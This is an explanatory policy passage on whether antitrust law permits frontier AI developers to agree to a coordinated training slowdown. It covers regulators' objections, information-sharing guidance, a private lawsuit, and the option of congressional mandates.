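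A judge would be suspicious of an agreement among developers to postpone their next models, because even one made purely for safety could bring them the same profits as a cartel. In Amodei's example, a developer loses $7 billion in a year because it spends $10 billion training its next model. If all developers agreed to postpone their next models for a year, it could instead make $3 billion, minus whatever it still owed for reserved computing. If it alone stopped training, it would soon lose that profit to rivals with newer models.

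Antitrust officials have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said that companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

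Kanter's answer works for many kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, provided they kept away from prices, output and business plans. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were already sharing information about distillation in April 2026. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably tell its rivals about a new way around a model's safeguards. It would be much riskier to tell them when it planned to start its next training run so that they could all wait, and Amodei asked to discuss something closer to that.

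The case for clearer guidance is stronger. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what should replace them. Companies can ask either agency to review a specific plan, but Just Security points out that a review often takes months, which is too slow after an urgent discovery about a model.

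On September 17, Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer could have a meeting but none had asked for one (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). He was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI. By early October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

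Guidance from the agencies would not stop private lawsuits, since it doesn't bind the courts. A suit filed by September 21 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow down, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Only Congress could firmly protect the companies. It could also make an exemption unnecessary by requiring every frontier developer to wait before training or releasing certain models, because companies that separately obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other. Amodei has written that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow the pace, since it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.
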